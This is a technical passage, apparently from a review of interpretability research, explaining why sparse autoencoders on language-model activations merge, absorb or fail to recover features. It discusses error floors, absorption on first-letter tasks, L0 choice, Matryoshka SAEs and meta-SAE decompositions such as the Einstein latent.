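The error floor is about 0.20 with 32 active latents and 0.18 with 128, as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average activation. Under the full formula, the floor makes up about two-thirds of the error for a dictionary of 16 million latents with 32 active. Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor, and suggested that the activations might contain other kinds of structure or unstructured noise.

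In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) called this leftover error dark matter. They found the matrix that best predicts an SAE's error from the original activation. The part the matrix predicts is the linear error, and the rest is the nonlinear error.

Missing features should appear mostly in the linear part of the SAE's error, which a matrix applied to the activation can predict. If an SAE has no "make sure" latent, its error on "make sure" inputs includes the "make sure" direction, at the same strength as in the activation. A matrix can pick out that direction, provided other features do not overlap with it too much. Errors that the SAE introduces, such as when a latent fires when it should not, are harder to predict this way.

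On middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the linear error shrank as the dictionary grew, but the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant at a fixed L0. On other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat. The nonlinear error also seemed to contain fewer unlearned features. A new SAE trained on it left about 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error, and its latents were somewhat less interpretable. A stronger encoder hardly reduced the nonlinear error, so a poor choice of active latents does not seem to be the main cause.

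Engels and colleagues tested their interpretation on an existing SAE's reconstructions, which are sums of known directions. When they added noise to a second reconstruction to imitate the SAE's mistakes, the noise appeared mainly as nonlinear error. A similar test on sums of random vectors did not work as expected, so the method may depend on structure that nobody fully understands.

If the researchers are right, much of the persistent error does not come from missing features, and an SAE could have a latent for every feature and still reconstruct activations imperfectly. The linear error may be a bigger problem for completeness. When the researchers extrapolated to larger dictionaries, they found that some of it would remain, perhaps because part of each activation is not a sparse sum of directions. This extrapolation assumes that the trends continue well beyond the dictionary sizes they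 had.

Curved features could be one source of the error that remains as dictionaries grow. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) analysed 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, but only six layers had enough dictionary sizes to estimate this error floor. Within each model, the floor was higher on layers where the activations were more curved and varied in more independent ways.

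To separate the effects of curvature and number of dimensions, Zaher and colleagues trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces. At the largest dictionary size, curvature alone explained 51% of the variation in error, and the number of dimensions alone explained 23%. The SAEs reconstructed the flat surfaces almost perfectly. Curved surfaces are probably harder because a few decoder directions can only span a flat space, and a curved surface bends away from it. Zaher and colleagues leave open whether the error would persist in an infinitely large dictionary.

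Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large SAE could in principle reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent, by having a direction for each activation. The error floors therefore describe trained SAEs of realistic size and do not rule out a dictionary with no error. But such a dictionary, like the one at the end of Dorrell's splitting argument, would list activations rather than features, so having zero error would not make it complete.

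## Why a sparsity penalty merges and hides features

Some gaps in a dictionary come from its limited size. Others come from the training objective, which rewards an SAE for using few latents on each input, whether or not those latents match the network's features.

### Composition: one latent for two features

The earlier example of coloured shapes shows how large this reward is. Suppose each of the three colours and three shapes has a direction of length 1, with all six at right angles to one another. The activation for a blue square is the sum of the "blue" and "square" directions.

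An SAE with six latents, one for each feature, reconstructs the blue square by setting two of them to 1. Its L0 is 2, and the sum of its activations, which the L1 penalty charges for, is also 2. An SAE with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only its "blue square" latent. That latent's direction lies halfway between "blue" and "square", and it has to fire at √2, or about 1.41, to reach the same point. The L0 falls to 1 and the sum to 1.41. (This assumes decoder directions of length 1. Researchers usually fix the length, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty just by making its directions longer and its activations smaller.)

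Both dictionaries reconstruct every object exactly, so the nine latents represent nothing new. They also make "blue" harder to find, because it is a component shared by three latents with other labels. This is called composition, and as Leask and colleagues point out, the sparsity penalty favours it even if the features are independent, so that blue things are no more likely to be square than red things are. TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, but their training favours composition for a similar reason, since merging two latents into one frees a place among the *k* that may fire.

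With more attributes, the SAE can merge some of them and leave the rest separate. Suppose each object has ten attributes with three possible values each:

| Attributes merged into each latent | Latents needed | L0 | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 45 | 5 | 7.07 |
| 5 | 486 | 2 | 4.47 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1 | 3.16 |

Merging attributes in pairs halves the L0 and takes only 15 extra latents. Merging all ten takes 59,049 latents, and if all combinations are equally common, each latent fires on only one input in 59,049. Dictionary size and the rarity of combinations therefore limit how far composition goes. A larger dictionary has room for more combinations, so composition should get worse as SAEs grow.

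Combinations also compete with rare features for the same latents, which is the main argument behind the combination reading of splitting. Suppose an SAE has latents for "blue" and "square" and room for one more. With λ at 0.1, a "blue square" latent lowers the loss by 0.1 × (2 − 1.41), or about 0.06, each time a blue square appears. A latent for a missing feature of strength 1 removes a squared error of 1 and adds a penalty of 0.1, so it lowers the loss by 0.9 each time the feature appears. The combination therefore reduces the total loss more if it is more than about 15 times as common as the missing feature. Lowering λ to 0.01 raises that ratio to about 170, but word frequencies, for example, differ by much more than that.

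A one-layer encoder can do this, at least in simple cases, even though the "blue" and "square" latents must be zero whenever the combined latent fires. Let *x* and *y* be the strengths of "blue" and "square", each either 0 or 1. Three latents compute *x* − *y*, *y* − *x* and *x* + *y* − 1, and set negative results to zero. The first fires only for "blue" alone, the second only for "square" alone, and the third only for both together.

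### Are the original features recoverable at all?

In 2024, researchers tested for composition in a toy network that compressed four features, two "colours" and two "shapes", into two dimensions. Each input contained one colour and one shape. The network placed the colours at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of the other, so every input landed in one of the plane's four quadrants. The researchers then trained SAEs on these activations.

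In one version, the colour and the shape in an input always had the same strength, so every point lay on a diagonal. Only one of five SAEs trained with the same settings found any of the original features, and the SAEs strongly tended to learn directions off the axes. In another version, the two strengths varied independently between 0 and 1. The SAEs learned the diagonals even more cleanly under nearly all the settings tested, although the researchers had expected this change to help the SAEs find the original features.

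This happens because the L1 penalty is slightly lower for latents along the diagonals. When the strengths are independent, the activations of four latents along the axes sum to 1 on average, while those of four latents along the diagonals sum to about 0.94.

In a third version, three-quarters of the inputs contained only a colour or only a shape. The axes should now have a lower sparsity penalty than the diagonals, at about 0.63 compared with 0.77. More of the SAEs found the original features, but no choice of settings made them do so consistently. It seems that the objective favoured the original features here but training got stuck before reaching them. The researchers also tried the orthogonality penalty that Till had proposed. It did not help, and hardly could in this setup, because the diagonals are as perpendicular to each other as the axes are.

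A serious objection to calling any of this a failure is that the SAE is trained only on points in a plane, and a different set of features could have generated the same points. When the strengths are always equal, the data consist of four rays along the diagonals, and the four latents that the SAE finds describe them perfectly well. The data contain no evidence that each ray is really a colour plus a shape. One of the researchers accepted this criticism of the first version.

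The objection is weaker when the strengths vary independently. The points then fill a square whose sides are parallel to the original axes. Coordinates along those axes are independent, but coordinates along the diagonals are not, since a point far out on one diagonal must be close to zero on the other. A method that looked for independent coordinates could therefore recover the original axes. Whether the features can be recovered thus depends on how they vary in the data. Even when they can be, a sparsity penalty can lead to the wrong ones, as it does here because the L1 penalty is lower when the diagonals are used as axes.

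### Absorption: general latents with holes

Merging independent features takes extra latents, because the SAE must still be able to represent each feature without the other. If one feature always implies the other, merging them takes no extra latents. For example, the word "lion" always starts with L, so a "lion" latent can always include the "starts with L" direction.

Suppose the network represents both properties as perpendicular directions of length 1. The natural solution is for two latents to fire on "lion", with activations that sum to 2. But the SAE can add the "starts with L" direction to the "lion" latent and keep the general "starts with L" latent silent on that word. Only the "lion" latent then fires, at 1.41, and the reconstruction is still exact with a dictionary that is no larger. The general latent now fires on words that start with L, except "lion".

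Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this effect in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and reproduced it with four features in a 50-dimensional space. One feature was present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. The team then made the second feature appear only when the first did, keeping its overall frequency at 5%. The first latent stopped firing whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent's direction became the sum of the two features. The SAE still recovered the other two features perfectly.

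Dorrell's proof about "dog" and "labrador" latents leads to the same conclusion from the theory.

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real language model using spelling, because the correct answers are known. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples of words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the activation at that word. For each letter, they trained a probe (a simple linear classifier) on labelled examples. They then found the latent that best matched the probe in each of the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

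No SAE's latents identified first letters as well as the probes did. Sparser SAEs tended to have latents that were usually right when they fired but missed many words, while denser SAEs tended to have latents that caught more words but were wrong more often.

One SAE on layer 3, with an L0 of 59, had a latent that looked like a clean detector for words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines how often a detector is right when it fires and how many of the true cases it fires on, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not fire on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A latent that responded to variants of "short" fired instead.

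The "short" latent pointed only slightly towards the probe's "starts with S" direction (its cosine similarity was 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's). But it fired about five times as strongly as the main latent, so it supplied roughly the same amount of that direction. When the team switched this latent off, the model's preference for the correct letter dropped far more than when they switched off any other. After they removed just the "starts with S" component from the latent, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect.

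This shows that the model used the general direction on "short" too, so the failure was in the SAE's latent and not in the model. Such failures are easy to miss because researchers often interpret a latent by reading the examples that activate it most strongly, and those examples don't include the words on which it fails to activate. A latent for deceptive behaviour could likewise fail to activate on some cases of deception.

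To measure how common absorption is, the team counted the words that a probe classified correctly but on which none of the main latents for the letter activated and one other latent clearly carried the letter information. To allow for ordinary splitting, they treated split latents together, such as one SAE's separate latents for uppercase and lowercase L. Absorption appeared in every SAE the team tested, including those they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, some of which were TopK SAEs. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of it.

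The count is probably too low, since it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent fires only weakly. It also cannot detect absorption beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter information to a later position in the text. Chanin and colleagues concluded that changing an SAE's size or sparsity can reduce absorption but not eliminate it. First letters form an unusually tidy hierarchy, so the absorption rate for more abstract concepts could be quite different.

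### Too few active latents

Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice, with lower values giving simpler descriptions but more error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that some values are incorrect. If L0 is lower than the number of features typically present, the SAE leaves out some features and also changes the remaining latents.

Their smallest experiment used five features at right angles, each present on 40% of inputs, so that two were present on average. The first feature tended to occur with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then started an SAE from the correct answer and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that answer, and the latents for the other four features each picked up some of the first feature's direction. When they reversed the correlation, so that the first feature tended to be absent when the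 others were present, the latents picked up a negative amount of that direction.

A simplified calculation shows how mixing one feature into another's decoder direction can reduce the SAE's error. Suppose feature A has strength 1 and is present on 40% of all inputs but on 60% of those that contain feature B, and that the sparsity penalty keeps the SAE from activating a latent for A when B's latent fires. The SAE's constant term can supply A's average strength, 0.4, on every input. Adding another 0.2 of A to B's decoder direction raises the total to 0.6 where B is present and lowers the expected squared error there from 0.28 to 0.24. If A is instead present on only 10% of the inputs with B, the best correction is to subtract 0.3 of A from B's decoder direction, which lowers the error from 0.18 to 0.09.

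Here the number of active latents is fixed and mixing features reduces the error, whereas composition and absorption reduce the number of active latents without increasing the error. The mixing can also affect nearly every latent, because most features are at least slightly correlated with many others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry could contain a small negative component of the "Harry Potter" feature, only because the two rarely occur together.

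They repeated the test with 50 correlated features, of which 11 were present on average. At an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered all the features. At 18, it mixed some of them but still got many right. At 5, every latent was affected, yet the SAE had a lower mean squared error (2.73) than the correct dictionary restricted to the same L0 (4.88). They also proved that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so training will move away from it wherever it starts.

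This undermines a standard way of comparing SAEs, which is to plot their reconstruction error at each level of sparsity and prefer the one with the lower curve. At a low L0, anyone using that method would reject a perfect dictionary. Correcting the L0 later in training may not fix the latents. When the researchers gradually raised L0 from 2 to 11, many latents stayed wrong, but lowering it from 20 to 11 worked.

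Nobody knows how many features are present on a typical input to a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose using the decoder directions to choose L0. These directions should overlap more if latents mix the same correlated features. The researchers therefore average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions and look for the L0 that gives the lowest average. In the toy model with 50 features, the minimum was at an L0 of 11, the correct value.

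They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, the average similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 of around 200 also did best on a separate test, in which a classifier has to recognize labelled concepts from a few latents. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, as do most of the ones discussed so far, including the Gemma Scope SAE with the hole at "short" and the largest GPT-2 SAE that Leask and colleagues trained.

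The evidence that 200 is too high or too low by any particular amount is much weaker. On layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, the similarity was nearly flat over a wide range above 200, with its minimum somewhere in that range. On layer 12, the minimum was around 200 for BatchTopK SAEs but between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU SAEs. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to have become cleaner and others more mixed, which suggests that no single value suits every latent. The researchers recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low.

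How well the measure works also depends on the angles between the true features. In the toy models the features are at right angles, so overlap between latents is a sign of error. If a language model has families of fine-grained features with similar directions, as Bricken and colleagues suspected, even a correct dictionary would have some overlap, and minimizing overlap could lead to the wrong L0.

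### Training general latents to work alone

If the objective causes these problems, a better objective might fix them. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* proposes one, named after the Russian nesting dolls. A Matryoshka SAE puts its latents in a fixed order and has to reconstruct the activation several times, using only the first group of latents, then the first two groups, and so on up to the full dictionary. For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers used groups that ended at 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The training loss adds up the errors of all five reconstructions:

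‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₅‖²

This makes absorption raise the total loss. In the "lion" example with two groups, suppose the small group contains the "starts with L" latent and only the full dictionary contains the "lion" latent. If the general latent fires on "lion", the small group captures one of the two components and has a squared error of 1. If it doesn't fire, the small group captures neither and has an error of 2. The full dictionary reconstructs the word exactly either way. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the error, but with λ at 0.1 it reduces the sparsity penalty by only about 0.06.

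The researchers saw the intended effect in a small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which now had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a latent for "Lily" and a general latent for female words that still fired on the name.

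On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they compared Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs that both had an L0 of 40:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The drawbacks are modest. Reconstruction is slightly worse, and training took about 50% longer with five groups. Performance on most tests held steady or improved as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, whereas other SAEs often got worse. The researchers conclude that these problems come from short-sighted training objectives, not fundamental limitations of SAEs. This is more optimistic than Chanin and colleagues' view of absorption, and the results support it, at least for absorption.

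The results are less clear for composition. The decoder directions of Matryoshka SAEs overlap less, and a meta-SAE (an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder directions) could explain 42% of their variance, compared with 55% for BatchTopK. This suggests that the latents share fewer components but still share some. Nesting also doesn't rule out composition in principle. In the colour and shape example, a first group of six latents would have to learn the separate features to reconstruct every object, but a first group of nine could learn the nine combinations and reconstruct everything perfectly at every level.

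The researchers also tested Matryoshka SAEs on a model that plays chess, where the relevant features are known because they are facts about the board. The Matryoshka SAEs recovered these features no better than the other SAEs did, and somewhat worse when L0 was high. The poor results at high L0 may be because the chess model's activations have only 512 dimensions, but the test still deserves some weight because it is one of the few that use a known list of features.

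What counts as a general latent also depends on the researcher's choices. With three groups instead of five, absorption was worse and reconstruction was better. With ten groups, absorption improved slightly, but the latents were harder to interpret and the model's predictions were worse when it ran on the reconstructions. Giving the smaller groups less weight in the loss brought the model's predictions back to the level of an ordinary SAE, but increased absorption. The researchers chose five equally weighted groups as a compromise. This is a sensible way to build a tool, but it gives no reason to think that the boundaries between groups match anything in the network. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting keeps the early latents general but doesn't guarantee that the same ones will appear in another training run or at another level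 of sparsity.

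## Atomicity: the Einstein latent and what its decomposition shows

If training for sparsity merges features, the decoder directions of a large SAE should share components. In *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* (2024), Bart, Michael and Patrick looked for such components by training a second, smaller SAE on the decoder directions of the first. They called it a meta-SAE and its units meta-latents. Leask and colleagues, a team that includes all three, then used the meta-SAE as their main evidence that latents are not atomic.

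### How a meta-SAE works

A meta-SAE never processes any text. Its training data are the 49,152 decoder directions of an SAE on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. It approximates each direction d as a weighted sum of a few meta-latent directions m, plus a constant vector c that is the same for every latent:

d ≈ a₁m₁ + a₂m₂ + … + c

There are 2,304 meta-latents, about one for every 21 latents, so the meta-SAE cannot give each latent its own and has to find directions that many latents share. About four meta-latents are active per latent, so each meta-latent contributes to about 85 latents on average (4 × 49,152 / 2,304). Because 49,152 examples are very little data for an SAE, Leask and colleagues trained the meta-SAE on the full set 2,000 times. It explained 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions.

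The researchers had GPT-4o-mini describe each SAE latent based on texts that activate it, and then describe each meta-latent based on the SAE latents that use it.

### Einstein, rugby and Android

The best-known example is a latent that responds to mentions of Albert Einstein. The first column below lists its six meta-latents and their weights. The second and third columns list the latents whose directions are most similar to its own, first in a smaller SAE and then in the same SAE. Each column is a separate ranking, so entries in the same row need not correspond.

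| Meta-latents (weight) | Nearest in the 3,072-latent SAE (similarity) | Nearest in the same SAE (similarity) |
|---|---|---|
| Science and scientists (0.31) | Economics, mathematics or physics (0.39) | "Physics" (0.50) |
| Famous people (0.30) | Science and scientists (0.39) | Famous scientists and philosophers (0.49) |
| Space and astronomy (0.25) | Famous people (0.37) | "Astronomer" (0.47) |
| German names, places and words (0.21) | Germany or Germans (0.31) | Edison (0.47) |
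| Electricity and energy (0.20) | Astronomical terms (0.30) | Famous writers and philosophers (0.45) |
| Words starting with a capital E (0.19) | WikiLeaks, Airbnb and other organisations (0.29) | "Scientist" (0.43) |

Most of the meta-latents are apt. The one for a capital E reflects the spelling of Einstein's name. Electricity is an odd choice for a physicist known for relativity, but Bart and colleagues point out that relativity and quantum mechanics are rarer concepts, and a dictionary of 2,304 entries may not have room for them.

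Other decompositions look less like definitions. The latent for rugby breaks into sports activities, sports leagues, activities in general, words starting with R, and Ireland. The latent for the Android operating system breaks into mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities (presumably because Android's developer, Google, is in California). Bart and colleagues call their examples "slightly cherry-picked". A latent for democratic principles and social equality has vaguer parts, including one for personal development and one for phrases about emotions. The most common meta-latent, found on 2% of all latents, has no clear meaning.

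Leask and colleagues therefore tested a random sample of 1,000 latents. For each latent, they gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of that latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent's own description from a list of five. The other four described random latents. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

The meta-latents clearly carry information about the latents they make up, but the test is easy because a rough match of topic is usually enough when the alternatives are random. If the alternatives to Einstein were Edison, Newton and Hegel, a correct answer would require the meta-latents to distinguish him from similar people. The test also leaks the answer slightly, because the latent to be guessed is among those the model used to write the descriptions of its meta-latents.

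### The parts resemble a smaller SAE

The meta-latents resemble the latents of an SAE of similar size trained directly on GPT-2's activations. Many have a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7 among the 3,072 latents of this smaller SAE, but not among the 49,152 latents that they decompose. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-latents' directions with the closest ones from ordinary SAEs and retrained only the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse.

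This supports their claim that large SAEs combine what small SAEs represent separately, which they first suspected from stitching. It also means the meta-SAE adds no new evidence about the network's basic units, since small SAEs have problems of their own. As with splitting, a direction shared by many latents might be a general feature or just an average of finer ones.

The meta-SAE also made splitting easier to see. Bart and colleagues trained another meta-SAE on the decoder directions of all eight of their GPT-2 SAEs together. In the SAE with 24,576 latents, a latent for the word "talk" had a single meta-latent, for talking and speaking. In the SAE with 49,152 latents, it split into seven latents. The latent for "let's talk about" combined the original meta-latent with one for "let's" and another for introducing a topic. The latent for phrases like "talking point" added a meta-latent for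 verbs used as adjectives and, less sensibly, one for explicit language.

The combination reading of splitting predicts this pattern, but the method itself partly produces it. A latent that exists in several of the eight SAEs appears several times in the meta-SAE's training data, so training favors giving it its own meta-latent. Bart and colleagues suspected that this largely explained the pattern.

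The two kinds of decomposition also differ in which latents they show as having something in common. Bart and colleagues linked every pair of latents that shared a meta-latent, then made a second set of links between latents that were similar to the same latent in the 3,072-latent SAE. They set the similarity threshold so that both sets had the same number of links. Only about 29% of the links coincided. So two methods can find similar parts but assign them to latents quite differently, and a statement such as "Einstein contains electricity" may depend on the method.

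### The missing 45%

An explained variance of 55% means that the parts leave out much of the latent. Suppose a latent's direction has length 1, and three parts at right angles to one another have weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.38. Together they explain 0.5² + 0.4² + 0.38², or about 55%, of the squared length. The remainder has a length of √0.45, or about 0.67, which is longer than any of the parts. The sum of the parts has a cosine similarity of about 0.74 to the original direction, barely above the 0.7 threshold for a match that Leask and colleagues used for stitching on GPT-2.

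Meta-latents may explain the Einstein latent less well than they explain the average latent. If its six meta-latents were at right angles and the constant vector were negligible, their weights would account for only 37% of the latent's squared length, leaving a remainder 0.79 times as long as the latent itself. The real figure could differ a good deal, because related meta-latents such as science and astronomy probably overlap.

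Bart and colleagues write that Einstein is "greater than the sum of his meta-latents" and that the remainder left by the decomposition may represent something unique about him, or may itself be decomposable. The remainder could also include noise from training the original SAE.

Even if a larger meta-SAE explained more of the Einstein latent, that would not settle the matter, because a meta-SAE with as many meta-latents as there are latents could have one just for Einstein. A more informative experiment would add the remainder alone to the model's activations, at its natural strength, and measure whether words such as "relativity" become more likely. If they do, and the six parts have little effect on those words, much of what the latent contributes is specific to Einstein. If the remainder has no more effect than a random vector of the same length, the parts describe the latent better than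 the 55% figure would indicate.

### Three senses of "not atomic"

The claim that a latent is not atomic can mean at least three things, and the evidence for them differs greatly.

In the geometric sense, a latent is not atomic if its direction is close to a sum of a few directions that other latents share. The meta-SAE tests exactly this, and it gives fairly good evidence that latents are not atomic in this sense, explaining 55% of the variance in their directions and leaving 45% unexplained. GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 dimensions, and in a space that size the best four of 2,304 random directions would typically explain only about 5% of another random direction. A trained meta-SAE could do somewhat better on random directions by fitting them, but 55% is far more than we would expect if the latents' directions had no structure.

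That comparison is too generous, though, because decoder directions could crowd into some parts of the space without being sums of a few parts. The missing control is to draw 49,152 random directions with the same average and the same correlations between dimensions as the real ones, and train an identical meta-SAE on them. If it explained nearly as much, sparse composition would not be needed to account for the 55%. (Bart and colleagues did have a random baseline, but they randomized the meta-latents. That tests whether the meta-latents are well chosen, not whether the latents are unusually easy to decompose.)

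Even a clear result on that control would not show which latents depend on which. The Einstein latent is more similar to the Edison latent (0.47) than to any of the nearest latents in the smaller SAE, but this does not make Edison a component of Einstein.

A latent is not atomic in the conceptual sense if the concept it stands for has parts. The main evidence here is the labels, which mix parts with associations. Being a sport is plausibly part of the concept of rugby, but Ireland is only a place where people play it. Bart and colleagues discuss a similar distinction from the philosophy of concepts. On the containment model, a concept has other concepts as components, whereas on the inferential model it only stands in certain relations to them, such as licensing an inference from "Einstein" to "scientist". They suggest that if the inferential model applies, latents might be better seen as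 a network of relations, which can be circular, than as a hierarchy with basic units at the bottom. They take no firm position on which model applies, and the 73% result fits either.

A latent is not atomic in the computational sense if the network itself uses the parts in its computation. This sense matters most for a canonical list of features, but the decomposition alone provides little evidence about it. A network could store Einstein as a single feature and place its direction near those of other scientists because they have similar effects on later layers.

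An intervention could separate these cases by subtracting the component for the German meta-latent, which has a weight of 0.21, from the activation whenever the text mentions Einstein. If that component is at right angles to the rest, a later part of the network that reads the whole Einstein direction would lose only about 4% of its signal (0.21²), while one that reads the German direction would lose everything the Einstein latent contributed to it. So if the network uses the parts, the subtraction should mostly affect predictions about language and nationality, not physics, and subtracting the same component from the latents of other Germans should have a similar effect. Removing a random component of the same length would be the control.

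### Moving Tokyo towards France

Bart and colleagues tried one informal intervention of this kind, to see whether they could change some of GPT-2 Small's facts about Tokyo into facts about Paris without changing the rest. The facts were country, language, continent and currency. They measured the probability of each possible answer because GPT-2 Small is too weak to write the answers reliably.

Each city had its own latent in the 49,152-latent SAE. Replacing the Tokyo latent with the Paris latent changed all four facts at once. The researchers then built versions of the Tokyo latent with some of its meta-latents removed and some from Paris added. One version changed the preferred language and currency answers to French and the euro but kept Japan and Asia as the country and continent, which no swap of whole latents could do.

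The details make it hard to conclude from this that the network uses the labelled parts. The successful edit removed three meta-latents, for cities, for names starting with T, and for Japan, and added one for features of words in Romance languages. The model still placed Tokyo in Japan even though the edit removed the "Japan" meta-latent, presumably because it still had other information from the word "Tokyo". The edit also left "Japan" only about 2.7 times as likely as "France", down from about 325 times.

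A stranger edit added a meta-latent for the letters "-us" instead. The model then placed Tokyo in France, with French as its language and the euro as its currency, but still in Asia. Paris doesn't end in those letters, and the researchers called their own explanation unsatisfactory. They had tried every combination of the two cities' meta-latents and found four of the fifteen possible patterns of change. A search that large might find a useful combination even if the parts were arbitrary, and the post describes no comparison with arbitrary parts. The team also didn't measure how the edits affected the model's behaviour in general.

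In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) used a more systematic method to measure how far the effects of separate latents add up. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents, removed random subsets of them from the activation, and recorded how the model's behaviour changed. They used 256 subsets to fit a formula that gives each latent a fixed effect and adds these effects together, then tested it on another 128. The additivity residual is the share of the variation that the formula does not explain.

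Suppose a behaviour requires both of two latents, so its strength is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. Across the four possible subsets, its strength has a mean of 1/4 and a variance of 3/16. The best additive formula leaves an error of 1/16, which is one third of the variance, so the residual is one third. If each latent had the same effect whether or not the other was present, the residual would be 0.

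Ma and colleagues compared the latents with random mixtures of the same 16 contributions. The mixtures spanned the same space and had the same total, so they differed from the latents only in how they divided up that total. They tested six behaviours, such as making verbs agree with their subjects, in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The latents had a lower typical residual in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. For verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the typical residual was 0.02 for the latents and 0.12 for the mixtures.

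This somewhat supports treating latents as units. If they were arbitrary divisions of the activation, random mixtures should often have done as well. But a random mixture of 16 latents is a weak baseline, and the experiment did not include meta-latents. One could divide the Einstein latent's contribution into its six parts and a remainder, and compare those with random mixtures of the same seven vectors. Lower residuals for the parts would be some evidence that the network processes them separately. The comparison only works where later layers respond nonlinearly to the changes, because otherwise every set of units has a residual of zero.

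### Reservations and objections

Bart and colleagues thought that meta-latents were plausibly "more atomic" than latents, but they did not claim to have reached the true atoms of the network's computation. They would not have been surprised if meta-latents were only as atomic as the latents of an ordinary SAE of the same size. Training rewards a meta-SAE for merging things, as it does any other SAE, so a meta-SAE may learn common combinations of combinations. The researchers did not expect stacking more meta-SAEs to keep producing more basic units. They also questioned whether smaller parts are always better, since "Einstein" may be a more useful unit than "man" for some purposes. The study used only one SAE at one layer of a small model.

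One commenter on the post doubted that the experiment could distinguish a flawed SAE from a perfect one, because even with an ideal dictionary, a smaller and lossy meta-SAE might succeed by ignoring rare properties. The commenter added that one could do something similar with any smaller SAE, and asked for a mathematical statement of what the researchers wanted from latents and meta-latents. One researcher replied that an ideal SAE would have no structure relating its features, so a meta-SAE would find nothing, though he was unsure whether such an SAE is possible or even desirable.

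That reply makes the experiment depend on a strong assumption. If the network's true features are related, as the fine-grained reading of splitting holds, a correct dictionary would also be decomposable. The geometric result would then reflect how the network arranges its features, not a defect in the SAE. Researchers who cite the result often don't mention this possibility. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* takes the result to imply that some superposition remains in the dictionary, and the non-profit research group EleutherAI takes it as a sign that SAE features can be somewhat arbitrary.

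Another commenter pointed out that a meta-SAE's training data is biased towards rare concepts, because it gives every latent equal weight however rarely it fires, whereas an ordinary SAE learns from tokens, so common concepts count for more. A meta-SAE should therefore make coarser distinctions among common concepts and finer ones among rare concepts than an ordinary SAE of the same size. As the commenter said, it is not clear which of the two is more fundamental. The researcher who answered found this plausible, and added that a concept that tends to split a lot would also get more weight, because it helps to reconstruct many latents. He expected similar results from decomposing latents directly into those of a smaller SAE.

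### Training latents to resist decomposition

If decomposability is a flaw, training could penalize it. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained an SAE and a meta-SAE together as opponents. The meta-SAE keeps learning to reconstruct the SAE's decoder directions, and the SAE pays a penalty for each direction that the meta-SAE reconstructs well:

penalty = exp(−‖d − d̂‖² / σ²)

Here d̂ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction and σ² controls how sharply the penalty falls as the error grows. When σ² is 1 and directions have length 1, the penalty is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, about 0.64 for one that misses 45% of the squared length, and 0.37 when the meta-SAE captures nothing. The SAE's loss includes the average penalty over all latents, multiplied by a strength that Levinson varied between 0.1 and 1.

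The main experiment used an SAE with 20,480 latents and a meta-SAE with 1,800, on layer 20 of GPT-2 Large. Levinson judged atomicity by two measures. One was how strongly the firing of two latents is correlated, averaged over all pairs. The other was a score for how well a language model's description of a latent separates real examples of it from altered ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Compared with an SAE trained without the penalty, the best of nine settings gave these results:

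| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between latents | 0.00227 | 0.00210 |
| Average description score | 0.230 | 0.248 |
| Increase in GPT-2's prediction loss | 2.5% | 3.1% |

The correlation fell by 7.5% and the description score rose by 7.6%, which are small gains, while the SAE's reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. Levinson also trained four independent SAEs without the penalty to measure the variation between runs, and their average correlation was about 0.00215. If that figure is comparable with the others, the penalty lowered the correlation by only about 2%. The strongest penalty made the correlation worse. Only 51.6% of matched latents had a higher description score with the penalty.

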